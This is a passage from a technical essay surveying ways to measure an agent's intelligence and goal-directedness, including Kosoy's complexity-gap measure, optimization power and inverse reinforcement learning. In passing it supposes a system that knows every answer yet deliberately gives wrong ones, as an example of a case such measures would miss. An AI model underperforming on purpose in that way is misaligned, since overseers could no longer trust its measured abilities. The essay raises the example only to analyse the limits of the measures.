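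Kosoy credits Orseau and Ring with solving the efficiency and duality problems. Their framework can also avoid the ontology fault, because utility may depend on the entire grid, for instance on the number of live cells. However, Kosoy finds the framework too general unless something constrains ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Orseau and Ring also say that we lack insight into ρ. It is also unclear what the score measures after the first step, because the agent may drift across the grid or merge with its surroundings. V(π₁) is therefore a score for the initial program, or for whoever wrote it.

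### Copies of the agent in the world

Kosoy proposed a more specific ρ, roughly the Solomonoff prior of someone who has watched the universe follow a given physical model for a long time. Utility can depend on anything the model describes, which addresses the ontology fault. She also argues that the choice of reference machine matters less as the model becomes more detailed. This may not help against a dogmatic prior, since observations of past physics cannot rule out a threat about actions that nobody has tried.

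The agent in this proposal is a property of the universe at one moment, such as the program in a robot's memory. One way to score a program is to take the expected utility of universes in which the robot turns out to contain it. This treats the program as evidence about the world. Another is to imagine an intervention that puts the program into the robot, whatever happened before, and take the expected utility after that, so that only the program's effects count. Kosoy shows that the two scores can favour different agents.

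In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study a case where the difference is large. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. If two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate.

Suppose two players each get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Υ compares policies while holding the environment fixed, and against any fixed opponent, defecting earns 0.2 more than cooperating. But if the opponent is a copy of the agent, changing the agent's policy also changes the opponent's, so cooperating earns 0.6 and defecting earns 0.2. Anyone who scores embedded agents has to decide which of these comparisons to make. Meulemans and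 colleagues hope that their idealised agents will set a standard for agents that learn together, but describing ideal agents does not provide a scale for measuring imperfect ones.

### Degeneracy and verifiability

Kosoy says her proposal solves neither of the last two problems on her list. For verifiability, she suggests replacing the Solomonoff prior with the closest distribution that a machine with limited resources can use, but she is not convinced this would be conceptually correct.

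Penalizing resource use can make degeneracy worse. Under a utility function that rewards sitting still, a stone is optimal and uses no computation, so it scores higher than a person who sits still after careful thought. When an agent's goal is unknown, an observer can always find a utility function that its behavior maximizes. Kosoy suggests it might make sense to ask whether an agent is intelligent without specifying U in advance. She later returned to the problem with her complexity-gap measure, which can also include a penalty for computation.

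## Measuring competence relative to a goal

Legg and Hutter score every agent by the same reward, which comes from the environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that they do this to avoid favouring agents whose utility functions simply have high values. If each agent were scored by its own utility function, an agent that assigned the value 1 to every history would get a perfect score without doing anything. But a fixed reward is a poor measure of competence for any capable agent that wants something else, such as paperclips in an environment that rewards staples.

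The 2025 essay that raised this objection proposes scoring agents instead on convergent instrumental goals, which are means, such as energy, that serve almost any final goal. To allow for bad luck, the score would depend on what an agent tends to acquire across many situations.

This measure still favours some goals over others. An agent that wants results quickly has little reason to build power stations, so it scores lower than an equally skilled but more patient agent. The essay also gives the example of agents that believe in Newtonian physics, some of which like to build arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, quantum computers. Those that do end up with more computing power than their rivals and score higher, although they reason no better. A commenter added that tasks with a single move, such as answering one question, leave no time to accumulate anything. The measure would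 therefore fail to recognise a system that knows every answer and deliberately gives wrong ones.

### Optimization power

Another way to compare agents with different goals is to ask how hard their results are to match. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. He counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and converts the fraction into bits:

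optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

An agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has exerted 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. Hitting a target that makes up a millionth of the possibilities takes about 20 bits. Only the ranking of outcomes matters, so inflating the values in a utility function doesn't raise the score. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes always scores 0.

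Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing, and calculates the probability under it of a result at least as good as the agent's. The score depends heavily on the default. A reader of that post noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. To score someone who gets one, we need the default probability of a taco in each place, and the reader considered finding these probabilities to be essentially the whole problem.

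A ranking also discards how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version that measures utility from the worst outcome upwards, but then adding an even worse outcome to the list changes the score, even if that outcome has zero probability. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

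Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that his definition ignores effort. An exhaustive search gets the highest possible score, and a rich person can buy results that a poor one cannot. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which he distinguishes from optimization power in a single domain. Another commenter warned against treating the score as evidence that an optimizer was present. If every optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was, even though chance alone produces a result that good only about once in a thousand times.

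Scoring outcomes also rewards luck. Someone who wins a lottery with a million tickets has achieved a 20-bit outcome. Yudkowsky suggests scoring the plan instead, by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. This requires knowing the probable consequences of each plan and having a utility function rather than only a ranking of outcomes. Every lottery ticket has the same expected prize, so a randomly chosen ticket is always as good a choice as the winner's, and her plan scores 0.

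### The random-policy measure

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, apply this idea to an agent's entire policy. The score of an agent G relative to a utility function U is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G on U]

where "as well" refers to expected utility and the random policy comes from a baseline distribution that the examiner chooses. If half of all random policies do at least as well as the agent, it scores 1 bit. If one in ten does, it scores 3.3 bits, and the score is 6.6 bits for one in a hundred, 10 for one in a thousand and 20 for one in a million.

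The players of the coin game show how the score depends on the goal. Suppose they play nine rounds with fair coins, and the baseline picks every guess at random, so all 3⁹ = 19,683 lists of guesses are equally likely. On average, a guess of "one" wins 50 cents and any other guess wins 25.

| Player | Goal used for the score | Lists at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "one" | Money | 1 | 14.3 |
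| Guesses "one" with a single slip | Money | 19 | 10.0 |
| Repeats none, one, two | Money | 12,259 | 0.7 |
| Repeats none, one, two | Repeating that sequence | 1 | 14.3 |
| Always guesses "two" | Money | 19,683 | 0 |
| Always guesses "two" | The house keeps its money | 512 | 5.3 |

The player with the private sequence scores barely above chance if the examiner scores her by money, but on her own goal she scores as high as the perfect money-seeker. One mistake in nine rounds lowers the score by about 4 bits. The man who wants the house to keep its money plays perfectly but scores only 5.3 bits, because his goal is easy to achieve. If every policy achieved the goal, even an optimal agent would score 0. This way of scoring improves on measures that give the maximum score to any agent that is optimal for some goal.

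With a uniform baseline, though, a recording that repeats "one" a thousand times would score 1,585 bits. Kosoy and Appel recommend a simplicity prior, under which a policy whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of about 2^−K. A program that repeats one word is short, so random draws produce it fairly often and the recording scores only a few bits. Under this prior, g also cannot exceed the complexity of the agent's own policy by more than a constant, because a random draw may produce that policy, which does exactly as well as the agent.

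Kosoy and Appel designed the measure for agents that are part of the physical world. They treat G as a program that the universe runs, and their prior covers hypotheses about both physics and the results of computations. They use a loss function instead of a utility function, so lower is better. The code of G affects the score because it determines the policy, and also because a selfish loss function refers to it: "my own happiness", unlike "Alice's happiness", means something different for each agent.

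This setting has no obvious counterpart to AIXI, because an uncomputable agent has no code to evaluate and no program can have an infinite score. Kosoy and Appel expect that programs with arbitrarily high finite scores exist, because a program can obtain its own source code and then search by brute force for a policy that reaches any given score. They have not proved this, and they expect that a proof would require extending their theory to unlimited time.

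Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, make a similar comparison for living things. They take the logarithm of the ratio between the effort a random walk would need to reach a goal and the effort the organism uses. Yudkowsky's definition does not account for effort.

All these scores require a goal to be given in advance. An observer who is free to choose U can take any agent and contrive a goal that brings it close to its ceiling. Even nine guesses chosen by rolling dice score 14.3 bits relative to the goal of making exactly those guesses.

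### The complexity-gap measure

Kosoy's complexity-gap measure makes the observer pay for the goal. A policy π has a score of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

In words, the simplest policy that does as well as the agent is at least g bits more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain the agent's behaviour. The agent's own policy is one of the policies π′, so g is at most C(π) − C(U). An agent cannot raise its score by making its policy needlessly complex, because a simpler policy that does just as well limits the score.

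The quantity C measures a policy's complexity and also counts the computation it needs. Kosoy represents a policy as a program that builds a logical circuit, which then chooses the actions one by one. C is a weighted sum of the program's length, the time and memory needed to build the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it. Building and running the circuit correspond roughly to training and using an AI system. Time enters as a logarithm, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as storing an n-bit answer.

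C(U) is defined in the same way for the goal, except that the program has to provide a discount rate and a circuit that computes rewards from the history.

The remaining term, D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), is a penalty on the agent's beliefs ζ. The default prior ζ₀ gives each environment a weight of 2^−C, so it favours environments that have short descriptions and take little compute to simulate. D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record events with a code designed for ζ when the events follow ζ₀. It is 0 if ζ equals ζ₀, and infinite if something with positive probability under ζ₀ has zero probability under ζ. An agent that gave every default hypothesis a thousandth of its usual weight would have a penalty of at most 10 bits.

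A goal contrived to reward the agent for doing exactly what it did now gives a g of about 0, because U has to contain the agent's policy, which makes C(U) about as large as C(π). For example, the dice-roller's nine guesses take about 14 bits to store, and the goal of making those guesses takes at least as many.

If the goal and the beliefs are fixed, Kosoy regards g as essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies instead of outcomes and each policy weighted by 2^−C. The match is approximate because a probability adds up the weights of all the policies that do well enough, while the complexity gap depends only on the simplest of them.

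### Why length alone is not enough

Program length alone would be a poor measure of complexity here, because for any agent with computable beliefs, grandmaster or beginner, the gap would never be more than a constant. "Find the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a program for a policy that does at least as well as the agent, and it is longer than the descriptions of the goal and the beliefs only by the fixed length of a search procedure.

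A penalty on computation prevents this. Suppose an agent faces a thousand puzzles and has to name a number for each one. A fixed program scrambles that number into a string of random-looking bits, in a different way for each puzzle. U counts the zeros at the start of each string, so the program for U contains little besides the scrambler. An agent that gets 40 zeros every time has found answers that come up about once in a trillion tries.

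If the scrambler has no weakness, a policy that does as well must either store the thousand answers, at about 40 bits each, or make about a trillion tries per puzzle. If each doubling of the running time counts as one bit, the search counts as only 40 bits in total, so g is about 40. An agent that achieves only 20 zeros scores about 20, because a million tries per puzzle would match it. If running time were not counted, both agents would score about 0, since the same short search program could match either of them.

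Kosoy later noticed that her definition can also work without penalizing computation, if one replaces C with Kolmogorov complexity K and makes ζ₀ the Solomonoff prior. These default beliefs add no complexity penalty, even though no program can compute them exactly, so a short description of an agent's goal and beliefs no longer gives a short program for its policy. If no computable policy can match the agent, which means the agent must be uncomputable, then g is infinite. Kosoy calls such an agent perfectly goal-directed.

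This version is seriously limited for agents that can actually run, because their scores still cannot exceed the length of their shortest program. AIXItl, which runs every program within given limits on length and time, might take a few thousand bits to write down, and its score could not exceed that however far one extended its search. Measuring real agents therefore seems to require the version that accounts for computation.

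### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal argued that the gap is always close to zero. A short program can turn any deterministic policy into a utility function by granting reward only as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy prescribes. Any way of shortening this goal also shortens the policy, because the policy can be recovered from the goal with a small, fixed amount of extra code. So C(π) should never be much greater than C(U).

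Kosoy agreed that this holds for the wrapped goal, but not for other goals. A chess program may be millions of bits long, and the wrapped goal is just as long. The rules of chess and the instruction to win might fit in a few thousand bits. The definition only requires a large gap for *some* goal and beliefs. The wrapped goal gives the chess program a score of at least about 0, and the goal of winning may give it a much higher score.

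The commenter would have been right about every goal if computation took no resources and beliefs were computable. Brute-force search also turns a goal into a policy with only a small, fixed increase in length, and it works for the goal of winning at chess as well as for a wrapped goal. Kosoy's reply therefore succeeds only because search takes computational resources or because the beliefs are uncomputable.

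A policy can also be encoded in the agent's beliefs. As written, the divergence term seems too lenient to prevent this, although Kosoy holds that it does so by excluding dogmatic priors. Consider an agent that recites the results of 10,000 coin tosses from a stored list. Let ζ assign 1% probability to ζ₀ and 99% to an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every round until the agent departs from the list, and 0 forever after. If U is the sum of these rewards, discounted slowly enough, any policy that does as well must reproduce the list, so C(π′) is about 10,000 bits.

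The divergence, however, is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, because ζ keeps a hundredth of every default weight. U is simple too, so the recitation gets a score close to 10,000 bits. The divergence term penalises an agent for neglecting default hypotheses but not for adding elaborate ones. Adding a penalty for the length of the shortest description of ζ in terms of ζ₀ should fix this, since that description would have to include the list.

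### What has a proof

The ceiling on g and the near-zero score of a wrapped goal follow almost directly from the definition. Kosoy's other claims are less secure. She argues that changing the reference machine alters g by at most a constant and never affects which policies are perfectly goal-directed in the version without prices. This would be a clear advantage over Υ, where a rigged machine can give AIXI a low score. But the constant can be large. If translating between two machines takes thousands of bits, the bound does not guarantee that the difference between 20 and 40 bits in the puzzle example would survive a switch from one to the other.

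Kosoy also thinks that making computation scarcer can lower an agent's score by at most a constant. An agent that is very intelligent by the standards of a world where computation is plentiful would then still be very intelligent where it is scarce.

She further believes one can prove that intelligence is rare. For any computable random process that generates policies, the policies should almost never score above some threshold. This conflicts with the coin-toss example, because tossing a coin almost always produces a list with no short description, and a longer list would raise the score further. The claim is more plausible if the score also penalizes the complexity of an agent's beliefs. A related conjecture is that the average score of such policies is at most proportional to the complexity of the process that generates them.

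Kosoy lists other open problems, including how to construct a series of policies whose scores rise through successive levels, and how much computation it takes to find a given policy's score. She also conjectures that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals, which matters for using these scores to infer U.

### Other treatments of the goal

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a measure similar to Kosoy's. An agent's telos is, up to a constant, the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. A utility function that always returns 0 is very simple and makes every behaviour optimal, so the measure also subtracts the bits needed to single out the agent's behaviour from all the others that are optimal for the same function. For the always-zero function, these bits amount to almost the full complexity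 of the behaviour, so almost no margin remains.

In the essay's examples, a pocket calculator has hardly any telos, because the goal of giving the right answer to each input is as complex as what the calculator does. A paperclip maximizer has a great deal, because it responds differently to each new obstacle but its goal fits into a short program. Humans fall in between. The essay suggests that human goals are so complicated that a list of evolved habits would describe people almost as well.

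The requirement that behaviour be optimal makes this measure unsuitable for imperfect agents. A real paperclip machine would fall short of the ideal in countless situations, and the utility function would have to count each shortfall as a success. Describing all these exceptions may take so many bits that a contrived goal becomes the simplest one, and then the margin disappears. Kosoy's definition avoids this because it only asks how hard it is to do as well as the agent did. (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on entropy instead of program length.)

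In 2014, Kosoy suggested giving the agent its goal when it starts. An idealised version of the agent's hardware includes a storage device that holds a program for a utility function. The agent reads the program, and its score is its expected utility, averaged over possible goals and universes. This measures how well the agent can serve whatever goal it is given, much as Goertzel's measures do. But an agent with a built-in desire for paperclips would ignore the storage device and score badly, so the original objection still applies. To test such an agent fairly, one would have to replace its goal and leave the rest intact, but this may not be possible for a mouse, for example, because its brain may have no separate part that holds its goals.

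*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to other goals by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means that what happens in the very distant future makes almost no difference to the utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can claim a single prize at any time t, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t. No policy is best, because the agent always does better by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it never gets the prize.

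Some hypotheses in AIXI's prior stop making predictions at some point. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting it as ignorance about what happens next and assuming the worst possible continuation. The choice of interpretation can reverse the ranking of two policies. In their perilous environment, a cautious action gives a reward of 1 each time. A bold action gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Suppose the first reward has weight 1/2 and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Under the death interpretation, always acting cautiously has value 1 and always acting boldly has value 2/3. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because no smaller reward exists in this environment. Always acting boldly then has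 value 4/3 and ranks above always acting cautiously.

The pessimistic interpretation has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if a program can approximate the utility function from below, another program can approximate the value of the best policy from below. This does not hold in general for the death interpretation when rewards can be negative.

One could measure an agent's competence by how far it falls short of Wyeth and Hutter's agent, which is optimal for each utility function. But the shortfall is in units of that utility function, so a shortfall of 0.1 may be disastrous for one goal and trivial for another. The random-policy and complexity-gap measures avoid this problem by converting performance into bits.

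In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) tries to derive the reward from the environment so that no one has to choose it. The examiner selects a resource, such as program length, running time or energy, and each choice yields its own reward, which McCane calls intervention complexity. He proposes two scores for an agent. Competence compares the agent's performance with the best an oracle could achieve, and learning efficiency measures how fast competence improves with experience.

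McCane proves that a program can compute the reward in polynomial time if the resource is the number of actions, but that the reward is uncomputable without an oracle if the resource is program length. His approach replaces an arbitrary choice of reward with a choice of resource, which is easier to state and defend. But a reward derived from the environment is not the agent's own goal, so a capable agent that wants something else can score as badly on McCane's measure as on Υ.

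## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goals of an imperfect agent

An observer who has only a record of an agent's actions must infer the agent's goal, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), before measuring how competently the agent pursues it. The record is consistent with several goals even if the agent never makes a mistake, and with every goal if the agent may make mistakes of any kind.

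### When the agent is optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this ambiguity degeneracy. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if, for every state s and every action a,

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Doubling every reward doubles both sides, and adding the same amount to every reward raises both sides equally. A reward of zero everywhere makes both sides 0, whatever the policy.

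Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the choice of a reward function's units and zero point superficial. Reward functions that differ only in these lead to the same behaviour in every environment, just as it makes no difference whether someone counts money in dollars or cents.

Potential shaping changes the reward function more deeply. It adds a term that depends on an arbitrary function Φ of the state:

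R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ the discount rate. Suppose a mouse gets a reward only when it reaches some cheese. Shaping can add a reward for each step towards the cheese if it also subtracts one for each step back. When the mouse leaves a state, it loses what it gained from Φ on entering, so shaping changes its total reward only by −Φ of the starting state, whichever route it takes. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can do so in some environments.

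Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add an ambiguity that depends on the environment. One can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. In the coin game with fair coins, one player may want her winnings, while another may value every guess of "one" at 50 cents and any other guess at 25, however the coins fall. Both always guess "one". If the house switches to coins that nearly always land heads, the first player changes to "two" and the second does not. Skalse and colleagues regard ambiguity as harmless if all the remaining reward functions would lead to the same result in the intended use. The two players' reward functions are therefore interchangeable for training a program to play with fair coins, but not with biased ones.

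### What other environments can settle

An agent that always takes the shortest route to square x of a maze may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y whenever that isn't a detour. Amin and Singh's experimenter tells these two possibilities apart by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y is worth something to it, and the distances indicate how much.

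Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can estimate the agent's reward for every state from its choices. The experimenter first finds the best state by letting the agent stay in one state or move to another. Each experiment tests many pairs of states at once and halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states, about 20 experiments determine every reward to within a hundredth of the difference between the worst and best rewards. The only alternative they cannot rule out is that every reward is zero.

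This result assumes that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches. The second assumption rules out shaping. If the reward may depend on the step from s to s′, changing the layout cannot reveal shaping, though changing the discount rate can.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that if an agent chooses partly at random in a known way, observing it under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to determine its reward up to an added constant. The reward's units are no longer arbitrary, because how often the agent takes each action shows how much better that action is than the others. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of experts is enough in some environments with exogenous variables, which the agent's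 actions cannot influence.

New environments can also help an observer infer an imperfect agent's goal. The man who falsely believes that the coins favour heads and the man who wants the house to keep its money both always guess "two". If the house announces that it will use two-headed coins, the second man stops guessing "two" and the first keeps guessing it. But this test works only because the observer is choosing between two complete descriptions, each with a goal and a way of pursuing it.

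### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without such a shortlist. They assume the observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and so would learn nothing more from further observation. The observer then looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call any such pair compatible with the policy.

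For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that outputs π when given that reward function. For example, a planner may ignore the reward function and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

In a constructed example, a man chooses between an apple and a slice of cake twice a day, and always takes the apple in the morning and the cake in the evening. The table lists five pairs compatible with this behaviour, and the snacks that a helper who believed each explanation would give him.

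| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | Helper's choice (morning, evening) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation at night | Takes the higher reward in the morning, the lower in the evening | Apple 1, cake 0 | Apple, apple |
| He wants cake but gets it wrong in the morning | Takes the lower reward in the morning, the higher in the evening | Apple −1, cake 0 | Cake, cake |
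| He wants nothing and follows a routine | Follows the routine for any reward function | Always 0 | Anything |
| He perfectly maximises a contrived goal | Always takes the higher reward | 1 for what he does, 0 for the alternative | Apple, cake |
| He perfectly minimises the negated goal | Always takes the lower reward | −1 for what he does, 0 for the alternative | Cake, apple |

Every menu is the best one under some explanation. Suppose the man values each snack between −1 and 1, so a day's total lies between −2 and 2. For any fixed menu, the man may value each snack on it at −1 and each alternative at 1, and the helper then loses 4 compared with the best menu. Tossing a coin for each meal limits the expected loss to 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum when the reward function is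 completely unknown.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. It also has a probabilistic form. To update on behaviour, an observer needs the probability of the policy given each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners p. For deterministic planners, each P(π | R, p) is 1 or 0, so the result depends entirely on P(p), the probability the observer gave each planner before seeing any behaviour.

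### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

Results of this kind, such as Hibbard's for equally weighted environments, usually disappear when simpler hypotheses get more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this weighting does not help here. They call the last three pairs in the table degenerate because each merely restates the policy as a planner or a reward function. They show that all three are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

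Two meals a day are too few to show this. Suppose the man's choices also depend on his mood, the weather and who he is with, and the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits to describe. The following numbers are invented.

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. If this instruction takes 10 bits, a program of 1,010 bits can compute the policy.
2. To describe the man who follows a routine, put this program inside a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward function that is always 0. With 10 bits for the additions, the pair takes 1,020 bits.
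3. To describe the perfect maximiser, put the program inside a reward function that pays 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Then add a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. With 20 bits for the additions, the pair takes 1,030 bits.
4. To describe the perfect minimiser, reverse the sign of the reward and replace "highest" with "lowest". With 5 more bits, the pair takes 1,035 bits.

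All three are therefore within 35 bits of the simplest pair. The additions stay the same length however complicated the policy is, so the gap would be at most 35 bits even if the simplest pair took a billion bits.

Other definitions of simplicity do not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a penalty for running time, but the routine follower takes hardly more time to run than the policy itself. The maximiser's planner would normally run the policy again for each available action, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can recognise the policy inside and run it once. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the routine follower, whose reward function is always 0, while limiting only that of the planner favours the maximiser, whose planner is a short search. Requiring both to be equally complex would still allow the man to be a routine follower in the morning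 and a maximiser in the evening, with the policy split between the planner and the reward function.

### Whether the true pair is simpler still

A pair within 35 bits of the simplest can still be up to about 34 billion times less probable under the Solomonoff prior. If the true pair were also the simplest, the prior could make it far more probable than all three degenerate pairs.

This could easily happen. Suppose "wants apples but gives in when tired" correctly predicts the man's choice in thousands of situations. The shortest program for his policy may then consist of this goal and this weakness. Each degenerate pair would have to include both, plus some code of its own, so it would be longer than the true pair.

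Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to assume that any pair people would consider a reasonable account of a human being is well above the minimum complexity. They state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it, but do not prove it.

- Human biases take many bits to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to state how large each such effect is.
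- Judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one account therefore seems to require information that the policy does not contain.
- Philosophers and economists have tried for a long time to find a simple method that derives people's goals from their behaviour, and they have not succeeded.

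The first argument shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy contains the effects of the same biases and may be just as complex. The second argument is stronger. The reasonable pair lets one calculate how far each of the man's choices falls short of his goal. Under the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial, because it is always zero under the first two and the same for every choice under the third. A description that yields both the policy and the shortfalls must be longer than one that yields the policy alone, unless a short program can compute the shortfalls from the policy. The failure to find such a program is some evidence that none exists, but the conjecture remains open.

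Physicists manage well with Occam's razor, even though the construction would also work in physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists every event. They can test their theories by prediction, but the helper can't choose among the five explanations of the man's diet that way, because all five predict the same choices. He needs the reward function itself because he wants to do better for the man than the man does for himself.

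The sign of the reward function is hard to infer whether or not the conjecture is true. The second row of the table reverses both the planner and the reward function in the first. Swapping "higher" and "lower" and changing a reward from 1 to −1 takes hardly any extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a compatible pair and its reversal have comparable complexity if the language can express a reversal briefly. Even if the first row were the simplest explanation, the second could be almost as probable, and the helper would have little reason to prefer apples to cake.

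### The size of the constants

The proofs assume that the conversions between pairs take few bits. A rigged reference machine can break this assumption, for example by giving the true pair the one-character description "0". Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and require a "reasonable" language, in which each conversion adds at most c bits for some c that seems intuitively small. A referee had objected that the corresponding constant in their draft might be large and asked for an upper bound. The published version has different theorems but still gives no number for c.

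The objection has some force, since 35 bits can decide between two explanations. It is less convincing as a way to find the man's true goal. In an ordinary programming language, wrapping a policy in a reward function and searching for the highest reward each take a line or two. The true pair would be much shorter than the rest only in a language built around human psychology. Choosing that language would mean making the assumptions about people that simplicity was supposed to replace.

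### Restricting the planner

Most work on IRL denies a different premise, that any function from reward functions to policies could be somebody's planner. If the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, only the ambiguities of the optimal case remain. Noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality is a weaker assumption, under which the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β · A(s, a))

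where A(s, a) is the advantage of the action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. The number β is positive, and the agent makes fewer mistakes as β grows. This excludes the planner that always takes the lower reward, and one that ignores rewards but still follows a fixed routine.

It also excludes the man who gives in to temptation, because he makes the same mistake every evening. Restricting which planners are allowed gives a definite answer, but that answer may be wrong if the real planner is not one of those allowed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which deviations from the assumed model several common methods can tolerate. It concludes that one can never realistically eliminate either ambiguity or wrong models from IRL, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

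A more principled restriction would treat people as making the best use of limited computation, in the spirit of Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. Many biases might then be optimal in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. (Other researchers try to learn the planner from data, or assume particular biases such as short-sightedness.)

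### Looking inside the agent

The argument also assumes that the policy is the only evidence. Two agents with the same policy may compute it differently, and Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows why this could matter. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. But Bob has been playing very confidently, as if he had them. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and believe, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want Bob to win, in the hope of flattering and seducing him, and believe, based on his confidence, that she will lose.

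Suppose an observer can read the program that Alice follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, the observer will think she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, the observer will think she wants Bob.

This inference relies on the names in the code. If nothing labels a variable as the chance of winning, the observer has to work out what it represents, and a brain has no labels. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Any such function would need its own assumptions, but these might be more modest than assumptions about behaviour, since it seems easier to say what makes a process a prediction than to list every way a person can go wrong.

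### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that simplicity should not be the only guide. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem also applies to people, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These assumptions define what counts as approximately rational and which goals are more likely, and they could supply the missing P(p).

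Talking is also behaviour, so the man's policy already includes what he says about himself. If he says every night that he regrets the cake, most people will take this as evidence that he wanted the apple. However, a planner that makes him choose the wrong snack in the morning can also make him lie about it at night. His words therefore support the first row of the table only if the observer assumes that people's statements about their regrets are usually true.

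Nobody knows how many assumptions of this kind are necessary. Ruling out the three degenerate pairs by name takes only a few bits, but slight variations on them would remain, such as a maximiser of the contrived goal who makes one deliberate exception. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions will be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data. They also warn that a wrong model of someone's reward function can lead to confident but disastrous decisions. One assumption that could apply to agents other than people is that an agent is usually good at getting what it wants. This would count against the man who always takes the lower reward, but the observer would also need a preference for simplicity, because the man in the fourth row achieves his contrived goal perfectly.

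## Inferring a goal from its simplicity and the agent's competence

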